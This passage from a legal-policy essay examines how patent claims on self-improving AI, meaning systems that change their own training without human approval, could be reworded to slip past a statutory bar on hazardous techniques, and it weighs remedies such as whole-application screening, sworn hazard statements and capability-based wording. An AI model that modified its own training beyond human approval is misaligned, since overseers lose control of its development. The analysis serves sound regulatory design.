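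The ship example may make hazards harder to spot. Gray tells drafters to stop leading with what the model is used for and instead describe changes to its architecture, training and data processing. As with DeepMind's method, an applicant could describe the improvement fully without mentioning a dangerous use. The new disclosure duties may not prevent this, because an applicant who claims only a way of training a model can meet them by describing the model's structure, training steps and parameters.

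## How a claim could be rewritten to escape a bar on hazardous AI techniques

Suppose a company invents a method that lets an AI system change its own training procedure without human approval, and the patent office has to apply a bar on hazardous AI techniques. The company, its claims and the bar are hypothetical, and the example only covers how a lawyer might word the claims.

Self-improving AI is a realistic target for a bar. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links that prediction to the current debate about AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In September 2026, U.S. Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards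 exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The bill would ban the activity itself, not just patents on it.

Researchers have already built limited versions. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) combines an agent that does a task, such as coding or grading mathematics, with a second agent that can modify the first agent and itself, including the procedure it uses to make modifications. The system improved over time and outperformed versions without self-improvement. The researchers ran it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with human oversight.

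### One invention in three claims

A candid claim might read:

A method of improving an artificial intelligence system, comprising:

- (a) the system generating a change to its own training procedure;
- (b) the system adopting the change, without human approval, if a test shows that it improves the system's performance;
- (c) training the system with the changed procedure; and
- (d) repeating steps (a) to (c).

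The drafter could present the same invention as optimization:

A computer-implemented method comprising:

- (a) updating first parameters of a model in accordance with second parameters, which control how the first parameters change;
- (b) determining the model's score on a performance measure;
- (c) selecting new second parameters based on the score; and
- (d) repeating steps (a) to (c) until the score meets a stopping condition.

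Or as data processing:

A data-processing method comprising:

- (a) storing one or more records, each having first values, second values and a score;
- (b) modifying the first values of a record in accordance with its second values, and calculating a new score;
- (c) replacing the second values based on the new score; and
- (d) repeating steps (b) and (c), and outputting the record with the best score.

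In the optimization version, the first parameters are the model's weights and the second are its training procedure. If its system rewrites training code as well as numbers, the company could define "parameters" in the specification to include program instructions.

A competitor who copied the company's system would infringe all three claims, but the two rewrites leave out who chooses the changes and whether anyone approves them. A claim with no wording about approval covers the method with or without it, so deleting "without human approval" makes the claim broader. This is a problem for any bar on acting without approval, because the hazard is a missing step and a drafter doesn't have to mention missing steps in a claim.

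Drafters could also take neutral vocabulary from existing papers. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes its method as "optimizing an optimization procedure". It searches over the code that surrounds a model and scores each candidate by how well it does research on a fixed budget. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a "search procedure" in which an agent modifies its own implementation using records of earlier attempts. Both papers openly describe their systems as improving themselves. A drafter could keep the words about searching, scoring and records, and leave out the references to self-improvement.

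### Three wordings of the bar

The bar could refuse patents on any of the following:

- **The technique:** a method in which an AI system changes its own training procedure without human approval.
- **The purpose:** a method for removing an AI system's development from human control.
- **The capability:** a method that produces an AI system able to improve itself without human approval.

Khanna's planned ban names the technique. The capability wording resembles a red line in the 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of international meetings of AI scientists. That red line would allow no AI system to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

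The table assumes that the examiner applies the bar to what the claim requires. A claim that escapes the bar may still fail for other reasons.

| Claim | Bar names the technique | Bar names the purpose | Bar names the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Caught | Probably caught | Caught |
| Optimization | Escapes | Escapes | Probably escapes |
| Data records | Escapes | Escapes | Probably escapes |

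When the bar names the technique, the rewritten claims escape it because they don't require the system to choose its own changes or to act without approval. The new vocabulary helps little. An examiner who knows machine learning would see that parameters controlling how a model changes are part of its training procedure, just as the Chinese examiner still recognized gambling after the applicant had replaced the gambling terms.

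A legislature could instead bar every claim that covers the technique, even if the claim doesn't require its use. But an AI system could carry out almost any training method without anyone's approval, so this rule would bar almost every claim to a training method.

Defining the technique is also difficult. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a self-improving agent as one that uses signals from its own execution to "durably modify its underlying computational components". A statute with that wording would probably also cover a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

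Salvaggio asks what the "self" is, and notes that Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. If some of that code trains the next Claude, it is unclear whether Claude is changing its own training procedure or a different system's. "Approval" is also ambiguous. An engineer who clicks "accept" on a hundred changes without reading them has, at least formally, approved them all. A drafter could also add the step "receiving an authorization" without saying whether a person or a program gives it.

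If the bar names the technique's purpose, even the candid claim might escape. *Hyperagents* says that self-improving systems aim to reduce reliance on human engineering, which a company could reasonably describe as saving labor. If the legislature used the words "useful solely" from the Atomic Energy Act, all three claims would escape, because each method could also be used to train a better spam filter.

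The capability wording is the hardest to draft around in principle, since rewording a claim doesn't change what a system can do. But the examiner can only read the application, not test a system, and the capability may depend on things the claim doesn't mention. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot that gets better at grasping objects doesn't thereby gain a way to edit a training script. A system called ENPIRE does give an agent that access. The optimization claim's method would produce a robot that grasps better if someone used it on the robot's grasping software, but it might produce what the bar forbids if they used it on a coding agent with access to its own training code. The claim covers both uses, and the applicant has no reason to mention the second.

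Some proposed wordings would be even harder to apply. A draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists "recursively self-improving AI", along with hacking and deception, among the "indicator properties of ambition", but an examiner could hardly identify ambition from a claim about parameters.

### The rewrites cover old inventions

The rewrites still have to pass the ordinary tests for a patent, and as written, neither would.

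In patent law, a claim "reads on" an earlier invention if it also describes that invention. Both rewrites read on population based training, a technique from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) that trains many neural networks at once and adjusts their hyperparameters during training. Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step).

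Suppose network A has a learning rate of 0.10 and a score of 61, and network B has a learning rate of 0.05 and a score of 70. Without needing anyone's approval, the system copies B's weights and learning rate to A, multiplies A's new rate by 1.2 to get 0.06, and continues training to see whether the score improves.

The optimization claim isn't new, because the weights are its first parameters, the hyperparameters are its second parameters, and the score is its performance measure. The data-records claim isn't new either, because the system stores all three for each network.

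If the drafter broadened the claims to include changes to a network's design, the claims would also cover automated architecture search. Google's *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (2017) describes a controller network that proposes a design for a "child" network. The system trains and tests the child, and the controller uses the result to make better proposals. Google's patent document *Neural architecture search* uses much the same language as the optimization claim. It describes adjusting the controller's parameters using a "performance metric" for each child.

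The candid claim might not be new either. If a "training procedure" includes the learning rate, population based training arguably already changes its own training procedure without human approval. A bar that named the technique could therefore block patents on routine automatic tuning, which few people would call hazardous.

The company could distinguish its claim from population-based training by adding that the model itself generates the new second parameters. In population-based training, those parameters come from copying other networks and making random changes. But that addition restores the feature that the bar is about.

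It may not be enough, because the idea of a self-modifying system is old. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* cites a 2007 article by Jürgen Schmidhuber on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself if it can prove that the change is beneficial. *Hyperagents* has been public since March 2026. A company that applies now can probably patent only a particular new method of self-modification, however candid or vague the claim is.

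### What DeepMind added to its claims

The rewritten claims would probably also fail on subject-matter grounds. An American court could reject them as mathematics or generic machine learning, following Recentive. In Europe they would avoid the exclusion by naming a computer, but they have no technical purpose to support an inventive step.

DeepMind's patents on population based training show how a drafter can deal with this. Claim 1 of the European patent, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2024), requires a distributed system that assigns a computing unit to each network. The units train their networks in parallel, without waiting for each other. According to the specification, they need to exchange only parameters, hyperparameters and scores, which reduces the data sent between them and avoids central control.

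The patent doesn't explain why claim 1 includes these features, but they fit the EPO's rule that mathematics can count toward patentability if it is adapted to particular hardware. They also allow the claim to cover training for any task. The specification calls the method "universally applicable" and lists uses from speech recognition to controlling a robot.

The American patent on the same invention, *Population based training of neural networks* (2025), doesn't require this hardware arrangement in claim 1. It describes in more detail how the system chooses new hyperparameters by picking another network and comparing the two networks' scores. Both patents combine the vocabulary of the two rewrites, with a "quality measure" to improve and "maintained data" to update. Neither main claim mentions human approval.

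DeepMind's patents are good evidence that both offices will grant a patent on automatic changes to training when the claim names no particular use. However, DeepMind faced no bar on hazardous techniques, and the patents present the technique as a way to train networks faster and more accurately.

### Amgen and the full scope of the claim

Generic wording also makes the enablement requirement harder to meet. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), about cholesterol drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* explains that Amgen had claimed every antibody that both binds to a certain part of a protein called PCSK9 and stops PCSK9 from binding to the receptors that remove "bad" cholesterol from the blood.

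Amgen's specification gave the amino acid sequences of 26 such antibodies, but the claims potentially covered millions. Amgen argued that scientists could make the others by following two methods in the specification. Sanofi answered that these methods were little more than trial and error. The Court unanimously held the claims invalid. According to Fed Circuit Blog, Justice Gorsuch found that the methods amounted to "little more than two research assignments", even allowing for a reasonable amount of experimentation.

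The rule applies beyond drugs. Manatt's *Supreme Court Holds Invalid Cholesterol Drug Patent* quotes the Court as saying that someone who claims "an entire class of processes, machines, manufactures, or compositions of matter" must enable the entire class.

Amgen defined its antibodies by what they do. The optimization claim has a similar weakness because it covers any way of using a score to select new training parameters, for any model. If the company has only made its method work on a small language model, a challenger could argue that getting it to work on a robot or a weather model is also a research assignment. This argument is probably weaker than it was for antibodies, since programmers can often adapt a training method by routine testing.

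The claim that openly states the hazard is also vulnerable, because it covers any AI system and any change to its training.

But enablement makes it harder to hide a hazardous use. Suppose the specification describes only how to tune an image classifier's learning rate automatically. That is far from enough to teach someone to build a system that rewrites its own training code. If the claim covers both, a court could invalidate it for covering more than the specification enables. The drafter could avoid this by limiting the claim to tuning, but it would then no longer cover the hazardous system. To keep that system in a valid claim, the company has to disclose how to build it.

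This only works if the hazardous use needs extra teaching. If the same steps work for both uses, a harmless example may be enough. (American law also requires applicants to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 a court can't invalidate a patent for leaving it out.)

Enablement challenges can also be slow. Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Holds Patents Must Enable Full Scope of Invention* notes that Amgen sued in 2014, nine years before the Supreme Court's decision.

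### Details that rescue a claim

A drafter would therefore have to add something to the generic claims, and the bar's effect depends on whether that addition reveals the hazard.

| Added detail | What it helps with | Does it reveal the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates changes to its own training | Novelty over population based training | Yes |
| Nobody approves the changes | Very little, since automatic tuning already works this way | Yes |
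| Each network trains on its own computing unit, in parallel | Technical character in Europe | No |
| The model recognizes speech | Technical purpose in Europe | No, but the patent then covers only speech |
| A new and cheaper way of testing changes | Novelty, inventive step and eligibility | No |
| More worked examples | Enablement | Only if they include the hazardous use |

Adding the parallel hardware wouldn't make the claim new, because DeepMind's researchers have already described it. Limiting the claim to speech recognition wouldn't make it new either, for the same reason, and would exclude the use the company cares about. Adding the new way of testing changes is much more useful, because it helps meet several requirements and doesn't depend on who proposes the changes.

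### The better training method

A company with such a test could leave self-modification out of the claim altogether. Let Q be a new formula that predicts, from a short trial, whether a change in training will still help after a full training run. The claim might read:

A method of reducing the computation used to train a neural network, comprising:

- (a) obtaining a candidate change to a training procedure for the network;
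- (b) training a copy of the network with the candidate change for a limited number of steps;
- (c) using formula Q to predict the effect of the change after full training; and
- (d) training the network with the changed procedure if the prediction exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a full training run takes 1,000 hours of computing and a trial takes 10. Testing 50 changes with full runs would take 50,000 hours. With Q, the company could run 50 trials and then one full run with the most promising change, which would take 1,500 hours in total. This is an improvement in training, and an improvement of that kind persuaded the director of the USPTO in Desjardins. In Europe the company might need to add a technical purpose or features adapted to particular hardware to the claim.

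"Obtaining" is the most useful word in the claim because it covers the change whether an engineer suggests it or the network generates it. The claim therefore escapes a bar defined by technique. It also escapes a bar defined by purpose, because its purpose is to save computation. A bar defined by capability would apply only if the examiner had evidence about which networks people would use the invention on and what access those networks would have.

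This is the strongest of the escapes, mainly because the applicant doesn't need to disguise anything, just as DeepMind didn't need to disguise its method in *Desjardins*. The specification can use a worked example in which engineers propose changes to an image classifier. If Q works equally well whoever proposes the change, then under *Amgen* the applicant doesn't have to describe a network that proposes its own changes.

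The company might want a fallback dependent claim in which the network generates the change. But that claim would reveal the hazard to the examiner, so the company would probably leave it out and accept the small loss.

This framing requires an actual improvement in training. A company that only removed the engineer who used to approve each change has no better method to claim, and American examiners generally treat replacing a manual step with an automatic one as obvious.

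The patent's scope is also limited, because competitors could still build self-modifying systems that test changes in some other way. The patent is worth little if those other ways are nearly as good, but if Q makes self-modification practical for the first time, the company controls the most valuable part of the technique. In that case, the bar would block patents on self-modification in general, which the prior art probably prevents anyway, but allow the patent that matters commercially.

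### When "objects" means people

Patents on computer vision (software that interprets images) give some idea of how often generic wording omits a sensitive use. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the research in 2025.

Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each document targeted. Half of the documents had more than one coder, and the coders discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

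| Main target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes and offices | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people's lives | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

86% of the patents targeted data about people. The researchers then searched the full collection by computer for words that indicate surveillance. They tested each word on ten patents and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which can mean a shop or computer memory. Among papers cited in patents, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

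Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers and patents often describe people as "objects". One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". One paper explicitly uses "objects" for both things and human body parts. Another claims to improve object classification and never mentions humans in its text, but a figure lists "person" among the classes in 3-point type. This is close to calling a pedestrian's age and gender "obstacle attributes" in a driverless-car claim.

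The researchers didn't count how often this happens, so the finding rests on examples. The table doesn't show that patent lawyers make the language vaguer than scientists do, because the difference between 9% and 13% could easily be chance in samples of 100.

A reasonable objection is that "object" is an ordinary technical term and using it shows no intent to evade anything. 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* notes that people in the field often use "object detection" for identifying anything in an image. The same software may find pedestrians, dogs and suitcases. A claim limited to "people" would let competitors use the invention on cars, so even a drafter who has never thought about surveillance would naturally write "objects".

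Most of the patents also name their human targets openly, which one wouldn't expect if the owners wanted to hide them. The papers' titles became less generic, moving from words like "shape" and "edge" in the 1990s to "person" and "action" in the 2010s. The study also defines surveillance broadly. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* uses a narrower category, algorithms that could surveil individuals or groups, such as facial recognition, and says that even these often have benign uses, such as tagging friends in photos.

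Some evidence points the other way. Kalluri told 404 Media that patent lawyers had described a "concerted effort" to establish in law that "object" can mean a human. But the article doesn't name a case or a document, and the aim may simply have been broader patents. Trinity College Dublin, where the co-author Abeba Birhane works, says jargon has increasingly hidden surveillance, but the study didn't measure a trend in such language.

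The objection seems mostly right about intent, but it doesn't help an examiner who has to enforce a bar. If honest applicants routinely write "objects" and "parameters", an applicant with something to hide can use the same words without standing out.

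## What would make such a bar harder to evade

The rewritten claims get past the bar because the examiner applies it to the claim, the applicant chooses what the claim mentions, and the bar's wording leaves room for an innocent use. A legislature could change all three, and American law already contains versions of most of the remedies, mainly in its rules for nuclear inventions.

### Judging the whole application

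A legislature could require examiners to apply the bar to the whole application, which would go further than China's rule letting examiners consult the specification. The closest American model is the screening of patent applications for atomic energy inventions, which already covers more than the claims. Under the regulation in the USPTO's *Statements to DOE and NASA*, the office sends the Department of Energy applications that merely "appear to disclose" such inventions, without taking a position on whether the invention works or falls within the Atomic Energy Act.

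Suppose the office applied this rule to the company with the self-modifying AI system. The company's optimization claim mentions only "first parameters" and "second parameters". But if the specification describes an agent rewriting its own training code, the application appears to disclose self-modification, and renaming the parts of the claim doesn't help.

The company might then delete the passage. A bar could limit this by borrowing from the rules on secrecy orders, which forbid inventors, on national security grounds, to disclose their inventions. Under the USPTO's manual, an applicant can sometimes get an order lifted by removing the sensitive material, provided the material isn't needed for enablement. Under a similar rule, a company that wanted a valid claim to the code-rewriting agent would have to keep the passage. A secrecy order also covers any other application containing a significant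 part of the same subject matter, so an applicant can't avoid it by filing again with a cleaner claim.

None of this catches the claim to testing training changes with formula Q, because a harmless image-classifier example is enough to support it.

The main drawback of a bar based on disclosure is that inventors often have to describe a danger in order to prevent it. An application for a monitor that detects when an AI system is rewriting its training code would describe that behavior. If disclosure alone led to refusal, the bar would block patents on safety measures and encourage applicants to leave dangers out of their applications. Disclosure makes more sense as a reason to send an application to specialists, which is how the atomic energy rule works.

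### Screening by content

Applicants have tried to steer applications away from strict art units by changing the vocabulary in them. This doesn't avoid the atomic energy screening, which covers every application regardless of art unit.

Doing this for AI would be harder because nuclear weapons have a distinctive vocabulary, while nearly every machine-learning patent application mentions parameters and training. The volume of applications is also large. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the USPTO received 475,223 applications in 2025, had 837,928 waiting for examination, and took 20.5 months on average to send a first response.

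Software could do the first sort. Suppose 500 of those applications are hazardous, and a program catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag about 9,900 applications, 450 of them hazardous. At two hours each, specialist reviews would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for eleven people. An office with thousands of examiners could staff that, so the difficult part is building a program that accurate.

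### Language models that draft and examine

*Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which language models vote on how to classify a patent from its text, and people can review flagged cases alongside the votes. The system sorts patents by type of innovation, but a patent office could try using the same method to classify them by hazard.

Models can also undo some of the drafter's work by rewriting patents in plain language. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures*, had a model do this for 9,433 patents, which cut their average length by almost 90%. Patent professionals checked 100 of the results and gave average scores of at least 9.7 out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and removal of legal language. A screener could read the plain versions much faster. Jiang and colleagues used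 them to test models on the opposite task, turning an inventor's notes into a patent application, and found that current models still have limitations at it.

Other tools automate recasting more directly. *ToC* (2025) rewrites claims to avoid prior art while keeping an appropriate scope, by giving a model ten kinds of edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym or dropping an element. A drafter could probably adapt it to a hazard bar by giving it the text of the bar instead of the prior art. *QuantumNovelty* (2026) simulates a panel of patent examiners, one of whom applies the Alice test, and uses the same model of the law to draft claims. An applicant could use such a tool to try hundreds of wordings in private and show the real examiner only the one that worked.

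The best evidence on whether language models help applicants or examiners more comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested ten models on the records of 480 recent American patents. The models had to write examiners' office actions and applicants' replies. Another model graded the results, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human experts. GPT-5-mini, the best model overall, averaged 9.2 out of 10 for its replies and at most 5.4 for its office actions. On subject-matter eligibility, the models missed 48.8% of the real defects, and their rate of invented defects was highest there, at 72.8%.

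A screener that missed half of the hazardous applications would be a poor basis for a bar. But the models in this test were small or are now old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better at both tasks. The comparison also favors replies, because a model writing one already has the examiner's objections, and because all 480 applications eventually became patents, so good replies existed.

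Automated drafting can also fail. In one eligibility case in *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a small model's amendments almost entirely missed the part of the claim that the examiner had rejected.

Screening models can also rely on superficial clues. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) found that existing programs for predicting novelty rely partly on a claim's length and patterns in its wording. A hazard screener that relied on wording would be easy to fool, because drafters can reword a claim.

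Language models probably help drafters more than screeners for now. Better models should reduce that advantage when the hazard appears somewhere in the application, since a capable model will recognize self-modification under another name. If the application leaves out the hazardous use, the screener has to work out what else the invention could do. Kahwaji notes in *Revisiting Industrial Applicability and Utility Criteria* that AI tools can already predict new uses for inventions. A screener could ask such a tool for hazardous uses, but it would return a long list for almost any general training method.

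### What the invention can do

In June 2023, Ryan Abbott, a law professor and patent attorney, testified about AI and patents before a U.S. Senate subcommittee. He argued that the law should define AI by what it does, because policymakers should care about its capabilities and behavior, not how someone programmed it (Abbott, 2023). If a driverless car negligently hits a pedestrian, it makes no difference whether the car used machine learning or an older technique. Abbott also criticized the draft EU AI Act for prohibiting social scoring by AI specifically, since a government that scored its citizens with paper and pencil would be just as offensive.

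Abbott was discussing AI regulation in general, but the argument also supports defining a patent bar by capability, because an engineer can often replace a barred technique with another that produces the same result.

One objection to functional tests is that they are vague and catch harmless work. Abbott's own definition of AI is "an algorithm or machine capable of completing tasks that would otherwise require cognition", which arguably covers a pocket calculator. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that defining terms and setting precise criteria would be one of the main problems for any American AI regulator, because courts can strike down arbitrary criteria. Kahwaji wants patent offices to consider an invention's social and ethical value when judging its usefulness, but concedes that social utility is hard to measure.

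Timing explains much of this disagreement. A court deciding the driverless-car case already knows that the car hit someone, while a patent examiner can only predict harm, sometimes from models that don't exist yet. Abbott's argument is therefore stronger for laws on how people use AI than for a rule on what they can patent.

A legislature could make the legal test less vague by tying it to a measurement. For example, the applicant might have to train a model with the method and report how many steps of an AI research project the model completes without help. This would work best when the applicant has already built the system and experts agree on the measurement. But an applicant can patent a method without having built anything, and requiring measurements would add a large expense for a small company or a university. Results from a small model may be a poor guide to how a large one performs,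 and an applicant who expected a bad result would choose the small one.

### Replacing "solely"

A bar that copied the word "solely" from the Atomic Energy Act would exclude almost no AI techniques. The table compares "solely" with two alternative wordings for a bar aimed at AI used for hacking or for improving itself without human approval.

| Invention | "Useful solely" | "Useful primarily" | "Capable of" |
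|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that uses AI to rewrite itself and avoid detection | May escape, since it could test antivirus software | Caught | Caught |
| Training a model to find software flaws | Escapes | Unclear | Caught |
| Testing training changes with formula Q | Escapes | Escapes | Caught |
| Faster arithmetic for any neural network | Escapes | Escapes | Probably caught |

"Primarily" seems the best of the three wordings for refusing patents. American copyright law already bans tools "primarily designed" to break copy protection. A drafter couldn't escape a bar worded this way by adding one minor civilian use. But nobody knows an invention's primary use when the applicant files, so examiners would have to rely on the applicant's account or guess. "Capable of" avoids that problem but would bar patents on much of ordinary machine learning.

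The nuclear rules suggest that a legislature can use different wording for different purposes. Title 42 of the U.S. Code uses the narrow word "solely" to define which inventions are refused patents, and it withholds patent rights "to the extent" that someone uses an invention in a weapon. It also requires inventors to report anything "useful in" producing or using atomic energy, which is a broader test with a milder consequence. A hazard bar could similarly use "capable of" to decide which applications need a specialist's review and "primarily" to decide which ones to refuse.

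The "to the extent" clause is particularly hard to draft around because it depends on what the alleged infringer did, not on what the patent claims. If the company patented formula Q and sued a rival for using it in a self-modifying system, the company would lose, even if its claim looked harmless. It could still collect royalties from people using Q in image classifiers, so the clause leaves much of the patent's value intact. The rival would also have to prove that its own system was hazardous, which it would be reluctant to do if such systems were illegal.

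### Requiring applicants to declare known hazards

The applicant usually knows more about the invention than the examiner, so a bar could require applicants to declare any hazardous uses they know about. Patent law has a partial model for this too. When an invention is useful in atomic energy, or appears to have "significant utility" in aeronautics or space, the applicant must state under oath how it came about. The government uses the statement to work out whether it owns the invention. The USPTO first asks informally for a reply within 45 days. If the applicant doesn't cooperate, the office sets a 30-day deadline that it can't extend, and treats the application as abandoned if the applicant misses it.

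A statement about hazards would need a penalty for lying. American courts refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the patent office about something important, under a doctrine called inequitable conduct. Since the Federal Circuit's 2011 decision in *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson*, the challenger normally has to prove that the applicant intended to deceive the office and that the office would have refused the claim if it had known the truth. The court made an exception to the second requirement for egregious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit. A sworn hazard statement would be more useful than a general duty to be candid, because lying in one might fall within that exception.

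This remedy could apply to formula Q. Suppose the company swears it knows of no hazardous use, then sues a rival, and the rival obtains internal company emails about using Q to build a system that rewrites its own training code. The company could lose the whole patent, including its rights over harmless uses.

Requiring applicants to declare only the dangerous uses they know of would discourage them from testing their methods for such uses. A legislature could require a minimum set of tests, but this would add to applicants' costs. The rule would also lead to more accusations that applicants hid what they knew. Before 2011, defendants in patent cases alleged inequitable conduct so often that judges called the practice a plague.

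Publishing the statements would also give readers a list of dangerous uses. The Atomic Energy Act keeps inventors' reports confidential, and a hazard bar could do the same for these statements.

### Challenges after grant

The bar would be harder to evade if patents could also be challenged after they are granted, because examiners will miss some hazards and others will appear only when someone combines an old method with a more powerful model. In Europe, anyone can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant, including on moral grounds. The United States allows a similar challenge with the same deadline, but Congress would have to add hazard to the permitted grounds.

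Competitors would bring most of the challenges, because they understand the technology and have a reason to pay for an expert. But a nine-month challenge period is too short for a hazard that emerges years later. A longer period would catch more of these hazards but leave every owner of an AI patent less certain of keeping it. When Congress revoked existing patents on atomic weapons, it promised the owners "just compensation", and a government that cancelled AI patents because of a newly discovered danger might have to pay too.

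A successful challenge also leaves the competitor free to use the technique.

### Secrecy and direct restrictions

That problem applies to the whole bar. Refusing a patent doesn't stop anyone from using a technique, and it removes an owner who might have stopped others from using it.

A hazard bar may also encourage secrecy. Abbott argues that owners may keep inventions confidential if AI systems produced them without a human inventor, since American law doesn't allow anyone to patent them, and that the public then learns less. Kahwaji reports a similar argument against strict tests of usefulness. Under a hazard bar, regulators and safety researchers could lose a source of information about what companies are building.

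Publishing a dangerous technique may be worse than keeping it secret. The enablement requirement benefits the public for most technologies, but not for one that the government is trying to contain. The strongest objection to secrecy is that it could keep the government from learning about the technique. The Atomic Energy Act addresses this problem by requiring anyone who makes an invention useful in atomic energy to report it within 180 days of having reason to think it useful, unless they describe it in a patent application by then. A similar duty for AI would let regulators learn about hazardous techniques without making them public, although it would be difficult to enforce against a company that kept quiet.

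A hazardous method could also become public before the patent office refuses to patent it. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and USPTO examiners take longer than that, on average, to send a first response. To prevent disclosure, the office would have to identify hazardous applications when they arrive and impose something like a secrecy order on them.

Mark and Scher examine restrictions that would apply whether or not anyone wanted a patent. One would require AI developers to get a government license to train or release certain models. Another would classify dangerous AI research, following the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret from the moment someone produces it. They don't endorse making either a priority, but they think both could survive in court if Congress clearly authorized them and drafted them carefully.

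Classification would face the harder legal test. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but not a model's weights. To stop someone from publishing research, the government would have to show a threat of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court settled the question. With AI, the government would have less evidence of destruction to show a judge, and it would have to contain research that people can share, and sometimes use, on a personal computer.

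A patent bar would probably be easier to defend, since an inventor who loses a patent can still publish, but for the same reason it would do much less to contain hazardous techniques. It could also give a regulator more time to update its definitions. Mark and Scher worry that these would go out of date while the regulator was still writing them, because a significant federal rule can need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period in between. But patent examination is also slow, so if the bar applied to pending applications, a regulator could often update its list of hazardous techniques before an examiner had responded to the affected applications.
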